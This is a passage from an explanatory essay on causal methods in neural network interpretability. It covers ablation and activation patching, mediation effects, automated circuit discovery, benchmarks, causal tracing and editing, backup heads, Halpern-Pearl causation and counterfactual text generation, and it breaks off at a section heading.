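Zero ablation changes nothing when h1 is already 0, as it is for 55% of random inputs. On the other 45%, it makes the first pair look equal and flips the answer. Mean ablation makes the first pair look unequal on every input, so it changes the answer only on the 10% of inputs where the pair is equal. Patching h1 from the run on 3, 1, 2, 5 has no effect because h1 is 2 in that run as well.

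The result also depends on the output measure. On 3, 1, 2, 2, resampling and mean ablation both give an average output of 0.0165, but the answer flips 55% of the time under resampling and never under mean ablation. A researcher who recorded only the average output would miss this difference.

None of these numbers is the true importance of h1. The main argument for taking values from a second run is that the component then only takes values it has on some actual input. But the second prompt also determines what the experiment is about. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that a model must complete with the right one of two names. If the second prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment is about how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

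### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, defines more precisely the effect that passes through a component. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin affects the disease the drug treats. The drug then has an indirect effect on the disease through the aspirin, the mediator, and a direct effect through everything else.

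Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this to gender bias in language models, with neurons and attention heads as mediators. For a prompt u such as "The nurse said that", they measured y(u), the probability of "he" as the next word divided by the probability of "she". Then they changed "nurse" to "man" to get a second prompt, u′. If z is the mediator and z(u) is its value on prompt u, the three effects are:

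- total effect = y(u′) / y(u) − 1
- direct effect = y(u′ with z set to z(u)) / y(u) − 1
- indirect effect = y(u with z set to z(u′)) / y(u) − 1

For the nurse, y(u) is 3.1% divided by 22.4%, or 0.14. For the man, y(u′) is 31.5% divided by 2.4%, or 13.1. The total effect is therefore about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect of an attention head, the researcher keeps the nurse prompt but copies in the head's activation from the man prompt. This is activation patching, so patching estimates an indirect effect. Many later studies subtract y(u) instead of dividing by it.

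A component's indirect effect can be larger than the total effect, so it can't be read as a share of the total. In the running example, changing the input from 1, 1, 2, 2 to 3, 1, 2, 2 raises k1 from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 0.02, so the total effect is 0.02. If we keep the first input and set only k1 to 2, the output is 2, so the indirect effect through k1 is a hundred times the total effect. Normally k3 would also rise to 2 and cancel 99% of what k1 adds. If we instead use the second input and hold k1 at 0, the output stays at 0, so the direct effect is zero and the two effects add up to 2 rather than to the total of 0.02.

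Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects in their models added up to approximately the total effect, which surprised them because the models are nonlinear. The definitions don't guarantee this, so it has to be checked for each model and task. Vig and colleagues also found that relatively few components carried much of the bias.

### Testing every connection

Large models have too many components to patch by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which looks for the circuit behind a behaviour. It patches single edges, and patching an edge changes only what the later component receives. The algorithm runs as follows:

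1. Start with every edge in place, and go through the components from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge into a component, replace the signal along it with its value from a second prompt.
3. If this moves the model's output probabilities away from the original ones by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge patched for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Return the edges that remain.

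On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable elsewhere. In one case, the result depended on the order in which it tested the edges. On two tiny transformers that other researchers had built to run a known program, ACDC did poorly when it replaced the original values with values from a second prompt, but it recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Values from a second prompt are therefore not always better than zeros.

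ACDC is slow because each edge needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching avoids this by using the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes when an activation changes slightly. Training already relies on gradients, and one backward pass through the network computes them for all edges at once. The estimate is

effect ≈ (value in second run − value in first run) × gradient.

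*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies attribution patching to the edges of a model's computational graph. The method, edge attribution patching (EAP), takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges.

The estimate can be far off because it assumes the output keeps changing at the same rate. Suppose we patch k1 in the run on 3, 1, 2, 2 with its value from 3, 1, 2, 5. k1 falls from 2 to 0 and the gradient is 1, so the estimated effect is −2. The real effect is −0.02, because the output cannot go below 0. If we patch in the opposite direction, into the run on 3, 1, 2, 5, ReLU holds the output at 0, so every gradient is zero and the method gives every neuron an effect of zero, even though patching h4 from 3 to 0 would change the answer.

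Syed and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a small language model, where the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance in the exact effects. EAP still recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this is because a circuit depends more on the ranking of the edges than on the size of their scores. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps (usually five) between the two inputs, and the compute it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps.

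### What the benchmarks show

Mueller and colleagues compared these methods on MIB, a benchmark with four models and several tasks. For each method, they kept only the highest-scoring edges, patched all the others from a second prompt and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right answer. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes and scored each method by the average gap between the circuit's preference and the full model's, so 0 is best.

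| Method | Runs of the model | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | One per edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | Two forward, one backward | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Grows with the number of steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Random edges | – | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

EAP-IG did best on average. Exact patching did much worse than its approximation on Qwen-2.5, a small model from Alibaba. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is partly because they had to run it on fewer examples. They also point out exact patching measures the effect of each edge alone, and removing many edges together can have a different effect.

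Later improvements have been modest. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which covers a competition on the same benchmark, reports good results from averaging several methods' scores and from dropping edges whose score changes sign between samples of the data. On the measure above, the gains over the best earlier method were about 0.01 at most. The edge-dropping entry also scored 0.45 on one task where plain EAP scored 0.09. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) changes how the gradient passes through the network, and its method came first on three of five tasks with Llama 3.1 and second on the other two.

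Circuits get better scores when the test uses the same kind of patching that found them. On the names task in GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 with values from a second prompt and 0.29 with means (lower is better), but the test also used values from a second prompt. Mueller and colleagues trained another model to contain a known circuit, so that they could count correct edges directly. On that model, means did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

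### From an effect to a location

An intervention experiment estimates the average change in the output measure caused by the replacement, over the chosen prompts. Joshi and colleagues say that for circuits this supports a claim about the effect of the chosen ablation on the tested prompts, but not yet a claim that the behaviour has a unique location. A zero effect also does not show that a component is idle, since a backup component may have taken over.

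Researchers often want to say more, namely that a behaviour is located in the component. The longest dispute about this concerns factual recall. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model sees the prompt and predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves all the activations.
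2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved activation.

The indirect effect of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at a single middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. MLP layers accounted for most of the effect at that position.

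Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. To test this, they developed ROME, which edits the weights of one such layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. On one standard dataset, 99.8% of edits produced the new answer. This looked like strong confirmation, because they had changed facts by editing the place where tracing had found them.

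Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested whether tracing predicts where edits work. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, and tried editing each fact at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better there. But at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

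ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But that can't be the only reason tracing explained so little, because when they repeated the experiment with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They conclude that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can override it. On this view, the tracing results may be right, but successful edits do not confirm them.

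The edits may also change something narrower than a fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that ROME's changes often fail to carry over to synonyms or to the same fact stated in reverse, and that many traces lack the pattern Meng and colleagues described.

### Edits at random locations

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared edits at supposedly special locations with edits at random ones. They studied truthfulness rather than factual recall, in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then added a fixed vector to each head's output to make the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch applied the same kind of edit to 16 random heads, it worked much worse, which seemed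 to confirm that the probe-selected heads were special.

They then trained the edit at each set of heads to be as effective as possible. At the 16 chosen heads, the trained edits worked about as well as retraining across all the heads, but trained edits at random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 random single heads, five were enough by themselves, and none of the five had a high probe score. The chosen heads' original advantage apparently came from how the earlier method built its vectors.

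The running example shows why a successful edit is weak evidence. On the input 3, 1, 2, 5 the answer is "alike", and setting either k1 or k2 to 100 changes it to "not alike". Either edit produces "not alike" on any input of small whole numbers, including inputs where the edited neuron is normally 0. The edits work because both neurons connect to the output, whatever the network normally uses them for.

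A trained edit can bring in information that the model never computed at the edited location, while patching from a second run only moves values the model did compute. Wang and Veitch's result therefore weakens evidence from trained edits more than evidence from patching. Still, their control is easy to run and applies to both methods. Before saying that a behaviour is located somewhere, a researcher should check that the same intervention has a smaller effect at random locations.

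### States the network never visits

Patching also has a weakness, because it can combine values from real runs in ways that never occur in an unmodified run. When we set k1 to 2 while k3 stayed at 0, each value was normal for its neuron, but k1 is never larger than k3 in an unmodified run. The output of 2 therefore came from a state the network cannot reach by itself, so the experiment may not show how the network normally works.

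Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often produce activations outside the network's normal range. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose normal activations fill a circle of radius r. One input gives the point (r, 0), measured from the centre, and another gives (0, r). Taking the first neuron from one run and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that some patches will leave the normal region unless it is a box lined up with the neurons. They also tested three common intervention methods on language models, and all three moved activations away from their normal distribution.

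Some divergence is harmless because later layers ignore it. In the running example, setting both h1 and h2 to 1 creates an impossible state, but the next layer uses only their sum, so the result is the same as for h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. This doesn't undermine a claim about what the two neurons do together, but it could mislead someone who wanted to know what h1 does alone. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim.

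Harmful divergence activates what the paper calls hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on normal inputs. The paper gives the example of a small network with three ReLU neurons that answers "A" when the neurons' sum is above 0. Either the first or the second neuron is active on normal A inputs, and no neuron is active on normal B inputs. A researcher might add the average difference between A and B activations to a B input, to test whether this difference makes the network answer "A". It does, but for one of the two B inputs the answer comes entirely from the third neuron, which is never active on a normal input. The experiment appears to confirm the researcher's idea about how the network recognises A, even though one of the answers came from a mechanism the network never uses on normal inputs.

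A divergent state can also have no visible effect on the tested prompts but change the answer in another context. Grant and colleagues add a context value and a third answer, C, to their network. Normally the network outputs C only when the context value is above 1. After the same intervention, it outputs C when the value exceeds 0.75, so a researcher who tested only lower values would miss the change.

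Their remedy applies to methods that learn which directions in activation space to patch. It adds a training penalty for distance between the patched activation and a target, the average of normal activations that have the properties the patch was meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the patches less successful. On artificial data, a version using only the penalty cut one measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions also worked better on classes they had not been trained on.

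Grant and colleagues acknowledge that staying closer to normal activations lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out, and they have no general test for whether a divergence is harmful. The penalty also cannot be applied to plain ablation, which has no learning step. For interventions in general, they recommend reporting how far the activations moved, excluding movement that has no effect on later layers, and repeating the experiment in other contexts.

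## Redundant causes, necessity and sufficiency

Ablation and patching rely on what lawyers call the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) repeats a well-known case in which this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so by the but-for test Suzy's throw was not a cause.

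### Two heads and one output

The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose attention heads A and B each have the value 1 when they write the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the output y is the larger value. In one model, both heads are active and either is enough to make y = 1. In the other, B is a backup that computes 1 − A, so it stays at 0 while A is active.

| Intervention | y if either head is enough | y if B is a backup |
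|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A, hold B at its original value | 1 | 0 |

Philosophers use "overdetermination" for the case with two active heads and "preemption" for the case with a backup head. A researcher who removes one head at a time would conclude in both models that neither head matters. Removing both heads corrects that mistake, but the results for the two models differ only in the last row.

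The running example has an overdetermined answer. On the input 3, 1, 2, 5, k3 is 2 and k4 is 3, and the sum before the last ReLU is −3.95. Setting k3 alone to 0 raises the sum to −1.97, and setting k4 alone to 0 raises it to −0.98, so the output stays 0 ("alike") either way. Setting both to 0 changes the output to 1 ("not alike").

### Backup heads and self-repair

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered backup heads by accident while studying how GPT-2 small chooses which of two names correctly completes a sentence, a task called indirect object identification. Their circuit of 26 attention heads included three "name movers" that copy the correct name to the output. To check whether other heads also did this, they replaced the output of all three with averages from sentences with unrelated names. The gap between the model's scores for the two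 names fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They labelled the eight most influential of these "backup name movers".

They suspected dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could teach it to cope with missing parts. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the answer's score. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the replacement. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

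In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied individual attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for many of their tests. They defined self-repair as the amount a head directly adds to the correct word's score minus the amount the score drops when the head is replaced. If a head adds 0.5 and replacing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so replacing the head raised the score.

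Part of the compensation for a removed head comes from normalization rather than backup heads. Before computing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They also point out that the "backup" name movers sometimes move names on ordinary text when nothing has been removed, so they aren't only backups.

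### Backups or counterweights

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does, and that no component switches on when another is removed. Suppose one head adds 1 to the answer's score and a later component always subtracts 0.7 times whatever that head adds. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The smaller drop looks like repair, but the later component follows the same rule before and after the removal.

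Full removal can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup, because it tests the removed component at only one new value. Ahmad and colleagues instead moved important neurons in steps between their values on a true statement and on a matching false one. A backup's response should stay flat and then rise, while a counterweight's should be proportional to the change. Of 81 later components in four models, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the neuron. In the name-mover circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test did the same, and the other three remain unexplained. The 81 components were selected for writing words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

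Other results suggest that both mechanisms exist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten heads were removed from Pythia-410M one by one, backup heads contributed more and heads that suppress copied words nearly stopped suppressing them. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer just wrote, even in unmodified runs. GPT-2 was not one of the five, so this pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

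A compensating component that acts as a counterweight belongs in a description of the unmodified run because it is already active there. A dormant backup is relevant only to what the model would do if another component failed.

### Mueller's argument

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that counterfactual tests bias interpretability research in predictable ways. The argument about missed causes has three premises:

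1. Researchers count a component as a cause if changing it changes the output, and they usually change one component at a time.
2. If several components are each enough for an output, changing any one of them leaves the output as it was.
3. Networks contain many components with similar effects, which is partly why developers can prune them without much loss.

Researchers therefore miss causes. Mueller adds that these omissions may not be random, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

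The third premise is the weakest. Mueller grants that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination, as opposed to backups, in a large language model. The effects of similar components usually add up, in which case each component has a measurable effect. Rushing and Nanda are also fairly unconcerned about circuit discovery, because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. An important head may therefore still stand out when repair hides much of its effect, though a borderline head may not.

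Mueller argues that this problem with yes-or-no outcomes also applies to networks, which produce continuous numbers, because researchers turn those numbers into yes or no when they use a threshold to decide what belongs in a circuit. A continuous measure can fail even without a threshold. In the running example, on 3, 1, 2, 5, the effects of k3 and k4 are visible in the sum before the last ReLU, but y, which is also continuous, doesn't change when either is removed.

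Mueller also argues that dependence is not transitive. B can depend on A, and C on B, without C depending on A. In the standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder.

In the running example, changing the input from 3, 1, 2, 2 to 3, 5, 2, 2 lowers h1 from 2 to 0. Setting h1 to 0 in the original run changes the answer to "alike", but changing the input leaves it at "not alike" because h2 also rises from 0 to 2. The input change would also change the answer if h1 were a bottleneck, meaning that every path from the input to the output went through it and the input could give it any of its possible values. Mueller expects few neurons or heads to be bottlenecks, although a layer's whole residual stream may be one.

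Circuit diagrams are ambiguous because arrows from A to B and from B to the output don't show that A affects the output. If researchers keep only components that affect the output, they may lose the steps that explain how B arises. In Pythia-70M, for example, an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a "next item" feature with no inputs. Mueller searched for causes of that feature instead of causes of the output, and found a chain from features for single numbers to features for number sequences and then for increasing sequences. The search also found features for citations, which probably reflected the dataset. Mueller recommends reading each arrow as a local claim, keeping some local causes and using more varied data to filter out the accidental ones.

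### Restoring and corrupting

To catch redundant causes, Mueller recommends intervening in both directions, building on *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, as in causal tracing, to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The corrupted run usually comes from a second prompt.

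The table shows the results of both tests on the two-head models and on a model whose output needs both heads. In the corrupted run, the prompt lacks the information the heads respond to, so all of them, including the backup, are 0.

| Model | Heads that noising reveals | Heads that denoising reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads needed | A and B | Neither |
| Either head enough | Neither | A and B |
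| A with backup B | Neither | A |

Heimersheim and Nanda use the first two rows to show that the tests are not symmetric, and suggest thinking of backup heads as the "either head enough" case. But a fully dormant backup has a value of 0 in both runs, so copying it in either direction changes nothing. Mueller's broader advice, to inject a high activation into an inactive component, would reveal B. It would also flag any component that can push the output in the right direction, even if the network never uses it that way, as when setting k1 to 100 changed the answer in the running example.

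A component can pass both tests without being the only cause. With 3, 1, 2, 2 as the clean input and 1, 1, 2, 2 as the corrupted input, both h1 and the later neuron k1 pass. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a restored component carries the results of all the clean computation before it, so restoring one late neuron can bring back a behaviour that also needs several earlier parts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) endorses testing both directions but warns that an average effect over many prompts doesn't establish necessity on a particular prompt.

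### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that handles redundant causes better than the but-for test. It concerns actual causes, meaning causes of one particular event, such as this bottle breaking. X having the value x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X had that value and the outcome occurred.
2. Under some permitted setting of other variables, changing X prevents the outcome.
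3. X contains nothing superfluous. This matters when X is a set of variables.

The versions differ in what condition 2 permits. The original 2001 version allows other variables to take values they did not actually have. To limit this freedom, it also requires that the outcome still occur under that setting when X keeps its actual value, even if any of the remaining variables are held at their actual values. Halpern's modified 2015 version allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values.

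When either head alone is enough to make y equal 1, each head is a cause under the original version. If we set B to 0, y is 1 with A and 0 without it, and likewise for B when we set A to 0. Under the modified version, we can only freeze B at 1, so removing A doesn't change y. The pair is then a cause and each head is part of it, but neither head is a cause by itself. In a model that needs both heads, each head is a cause by itself under both versions, so only the modified version distinguishes the two models.

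The two versions agree about the backup. If we freeze B at its actual value of 0 and remove A, y falls to 0, so A is a cause. B's value of 0 is not a cause, because turning B on can't lower y. Researchers can run this test on real models. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small while freezing likely backups at their original outputs, and the gap between the two names' scores dropped sharply.

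Whether a head counts as a cause also depends on the chosen variables. If we add variables that record whether A alone, B alone or both produced the output, each active head is a full cause under the modified version, because we can hold "B alone" at its actual value of 0, and removing A then prevents the output. Halpern considers this desirable, because someone who includes such variables presumably cares how the outcome came about.

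### The cost of testing sets

Applying the definition requires a search. Under the modified version, checking a proposed set of frozen variables takes one run, but there may be exponentially many sets. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that always decides this in polynomial time. The original version is harder, because each candidate setting must also pass the check on the remaining variables.

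Finding joint causes means testing sets of components, and there are too many sets to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10^43 sets in total. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether their circuit was complete, meaning that removing any set of heads should affect the circuit and the full model about equally. The circuit's 26 heads have 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads revealed only small discrepancies, and the random subsets alone would have made the circuit look complete. But a greedy search, which built up sets one component at a time, found a discrepancy equal to 87% of the model's original score gap.

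*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found that in the name-mover circuit, combinations in which either component is enough usually involved components in nearby layers, which suggests one way to narrow the search.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of the search by starting from known causes. They measure how much removing each head changes the output, first with the name movers in place and then without them, and rank the heads by how much this effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head while the main heads are in place. Adding the heads they found to an incomplete circuit roughly halved its incompleteness score, from 0.47 to 0.24.

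The method starts by removing a set of main heads, so those heads must be identified first. If two heads are equally active and either alone is enough, ablating heads one at a time won't identify them. Restoring heads in a corrupted run is a better place to start.

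## Counterfactuals about a single run

Whether an attention head was an actual cause depends on what would have happened in a particular run if the head had taken a different value. Nobody could check this for the patients in the drug example, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same input with the head's value changed. For networks, counterfactual questions (rung three) may therefore be no harder to answer than interventional ones (rung two).

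### Abduction, action and prediction

The calculation for the untreated patient who died followed the three steps that Pearl uses for any counterfactual:

1. Abduction: infer the exogenous values, or a probability distribution over them, from what happened.
2. Action: make the change.
3. Prediction: recompute everything else with the same exogenous values.

Suppose the network in the running example received 3, 1, 2, 2 and returned "not alike". Would it have returned "alike" if h1 and h2 had both been 0, as they are when the first pair is equal? The input is the only exogenous variable and we know it, so abduction requires no inference. With h1 and h2 set to 0, all four k neurons and y are 0, so the network would have returned "alike".

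Abduction matters when part of the record is missing. Suppose the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9 and the log contains only the answer, "not alike". Exactly one pair must have been unequal, and both pairs are equally likely to be that one. Setting h1 and h2 to 0 produces "alike" only if the second pair was equal, so the probability of "alike" is 50%.

| What we know about the run | Probability of "alike" with h1 and h2 set to 0 |
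|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| The answer was "not alike" | 50% |
| The input was 3, 1, 2, 2 | 100% |

The top row is a rung-two intervention effect averaged over all inputs. The other two rows are counterfactuals, and they differ from that average because they use facts about the run.

### Whether rungs two and three collapse

The bottom row is also the result of an intervention. A researcher who sets the input to 3, 1, 2, 2 and sets h1 and h2 to 0 does exactly the same calculation. In general, if a run had input x₀, activation h₀ and output y₀, and h′ is a different value for the activation, then

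P(Yₕ′ = y | x₀, h₀, y₀) = P(Y = y | do(x₀), do(h′)).

The recorded h₀ and y₀ make no difference because x₀ already determines them. Both sides are 0 or 1 because the input and the intervention determine everything in the network. So rungs two and three give the same answer for each input.

This doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns people who know only the probabilities that interventions produce. Emadi constructs models with 2m variables in which 2^m sets of counterfactual answers fit the results of every intervention. Those interventions don't include setting the exogenous variables, but a researcher sets a network's exogenous variable whenever they choose an input.

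Joshi and colleagues define counterfactual claims as claims about what a model would have output for the same prompt under an intervention that nobody observed, and they hold that such claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Taken literally, this is too pessimistic about interventions on activations, because a researcher can perform the intervention on that prompt and look at the output. In their own refusal example, they accept that a rung-three result can support the claim that a given change would have caused the model to refuse in that run.

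Much of the disagreement comes from what they count as counterfactual. They also place two other claims on rung three: that a sparse autoencoder has found a unique set of concepts, and that a feature stands for the concept in its label. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. One common pattern was to describe a patching result with a word like "encodes". They treat such wording as potentially counterfactual, and no single rerun could establish claims like these.

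### What a rerun can settle

A rerun on the original input settles a claim that specifies an activation, its new value and what else stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues are right that the claim needs to state what stays fixed. In the earlier example with a backup head, removing head A has no effect if the backup is free to respond, but changes the output if the researcher freezes the backup at its original value. These results are answers to two different counterfactual questions.

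In their question about refusal, Joshi and colleagues start from the desired output and look for a change that would have produced it. Reruns can test each candidate change, but many may work. On the input 3, 1, 2, 2, lowering h1 from 2 to 0 changes the answer to "alike", and so does raising h3 from 0 to 0.011. A researcher who looked only for the smallest change would find the one to h3 and miss the one to h1.

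Counterfactuals about concepts are harder, because the researcher has to decide which activations represent the concept. Suppose a researcher asks what the network would have output on 3, 1, 2, 2 if it had represented the first pair as equal. Setting h1 and h2 to 0 gives "alike". But k3 also encodes the gap between the first two numbers, so a probe on k3 could be used to determine perfectly whether they are equal. If the researcher relied on that probe and set k3 to 0, the output would be 2, or "not alike", because k1 would still be 2. The two reruns give opposite answers to what sounds like the same question, even though both are exact.

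In the running example, the weights show that k3 is only one of the places that the first pair's gap reaches. In a large model, the researcher may not know where a concept is, or whether the model has a variable for it, so Joshi and colleagues' demand for supervision makes sense. They point out, for example, that testing whether a model represents sentiment separately from topic requires cases where one changes and the other doesn't.

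An average over prompts can also hide the effects on individual prompts. If the inputs are random zeros and ones, the network answers "alike" half of the time, both before and after h1 and h2 are set to 0. The average effect is zero, but half of the individual answers change. When only the first pair is unequal, "not alike" becomes "alike", and when both pairs are unequal, "alike" becomes "not alike". The two medical models in the first section likewise matched on every average but differed on individual patients. With a network, the researcher can avoid this problem by recording the effect on each prompt.

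A rerun also tests only one input, and as the ablation of h1 showed, the same change can matter on one input and not on another. The weights determine the result for every possible input, so we can check a claim about an untested prompt by running that prompt. But nobody can run every prompt, so a general claim needs an account of how the network works that predicts the results of new runs.

### When the model samples its words

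Generating text adds randomness after the network has computed the probabilities for the next token. A sampler draws a token from those probabilities and adds it to the text, which becomes the network's next input. At a temperature of zero, the sampler always picks the most probable token, so a rerun still gives the counterfactual. At higher temperatures, the random draw is another exogenous variable, and its value can't be determined from the text.

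*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that writes that its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. The counterfactual question is what it would have written next if it had written "purple" instead. Replacing "blue" with "purple" and letting the model continue might produce a remark about lavender or just "Thanks for asking". In the second case, the change of subject may be due to new random draws during sampling rather than to the word "purple".

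Chatzi and colleagues therefore keep the random draw fixed, using a method called the Gumbel-max trick. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, independently developed a similar approach. The sampler gives each token t a score and outputs the token with the highest one:

score of t = log p(t) + G(t),

where p(t) is the probability that the network gives the token. G(t) is a random number, drawn separately for each token from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value no greater than g is exp(−exp(−g)). With this distribution, each token wins with exactly probability p(t). The score separates the network's contribution from chance, so a researcher can change the probabilities and keep the random numbers.

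Chatzi and colleagues build this sampler into the model and save the state of the random number generator at every step. They can then regenerate the original random numbers, so abduction is trivial and there is a single counterfactual text. Ravfogel and colleagues start from a text whose random numbers nobody saved, and infer values that could have produced it. At each position, they:

1. draw a winning score for the token that appears in the text;
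2. draw scores for all the other tokens, restricted to values below the winning score;
3. subtract the network's contribution from each score, which leaves the random numbers.

Many sets of random numbers could have produced the same text, so repeating the procedure with different sets gives a distribution of counterfactual texts. If the researcher changes nothing in the model, every set reproduces the original text exactly.

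### The same draw or a fresh one

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Sander Beckers argues for a simpler method, which is to run the model on the altered prompt and sample afresh. An example shows how the two methods differ. A model can answer only "blue" or "red", and the probability of "blue" is 0.6 under the actual prompt and 0.8 under an altered one.

With two tokens, the Gumbel-max method is equivalent to drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and answering "blue" if u is less than the probability of "blue". That probability is 0.6 under the original prompt and 0.8 under the altered one. If the model originally answered "blue", u was below 0.6 and so also below 0.8, which means the answer under the altered prompt would have been "blue" too. If it answered "red", u was between 0.6 and 1. Half of that range is below 0.8, so the answer under the altered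 prompt would have been "blue" with probability 0.5. Sampling afresh from the altered prompt gives "blue" with probability 0.8, whichever answer the model originally gave.

| Actual answer | Probability of "blue" with the same draw | Probability of "blue" with a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 0.8 |
| Red | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average over actual answers | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The methods give the same average, which is the rung-two effect of the altered prompt, but different results for individual conversations. The altered prompt would have changed 20% of the answers with the same random draw and 44% with a fresh one. Running the two prompts many times and counting the answers cannot show which figure is right.

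### Reasons to keep the draw

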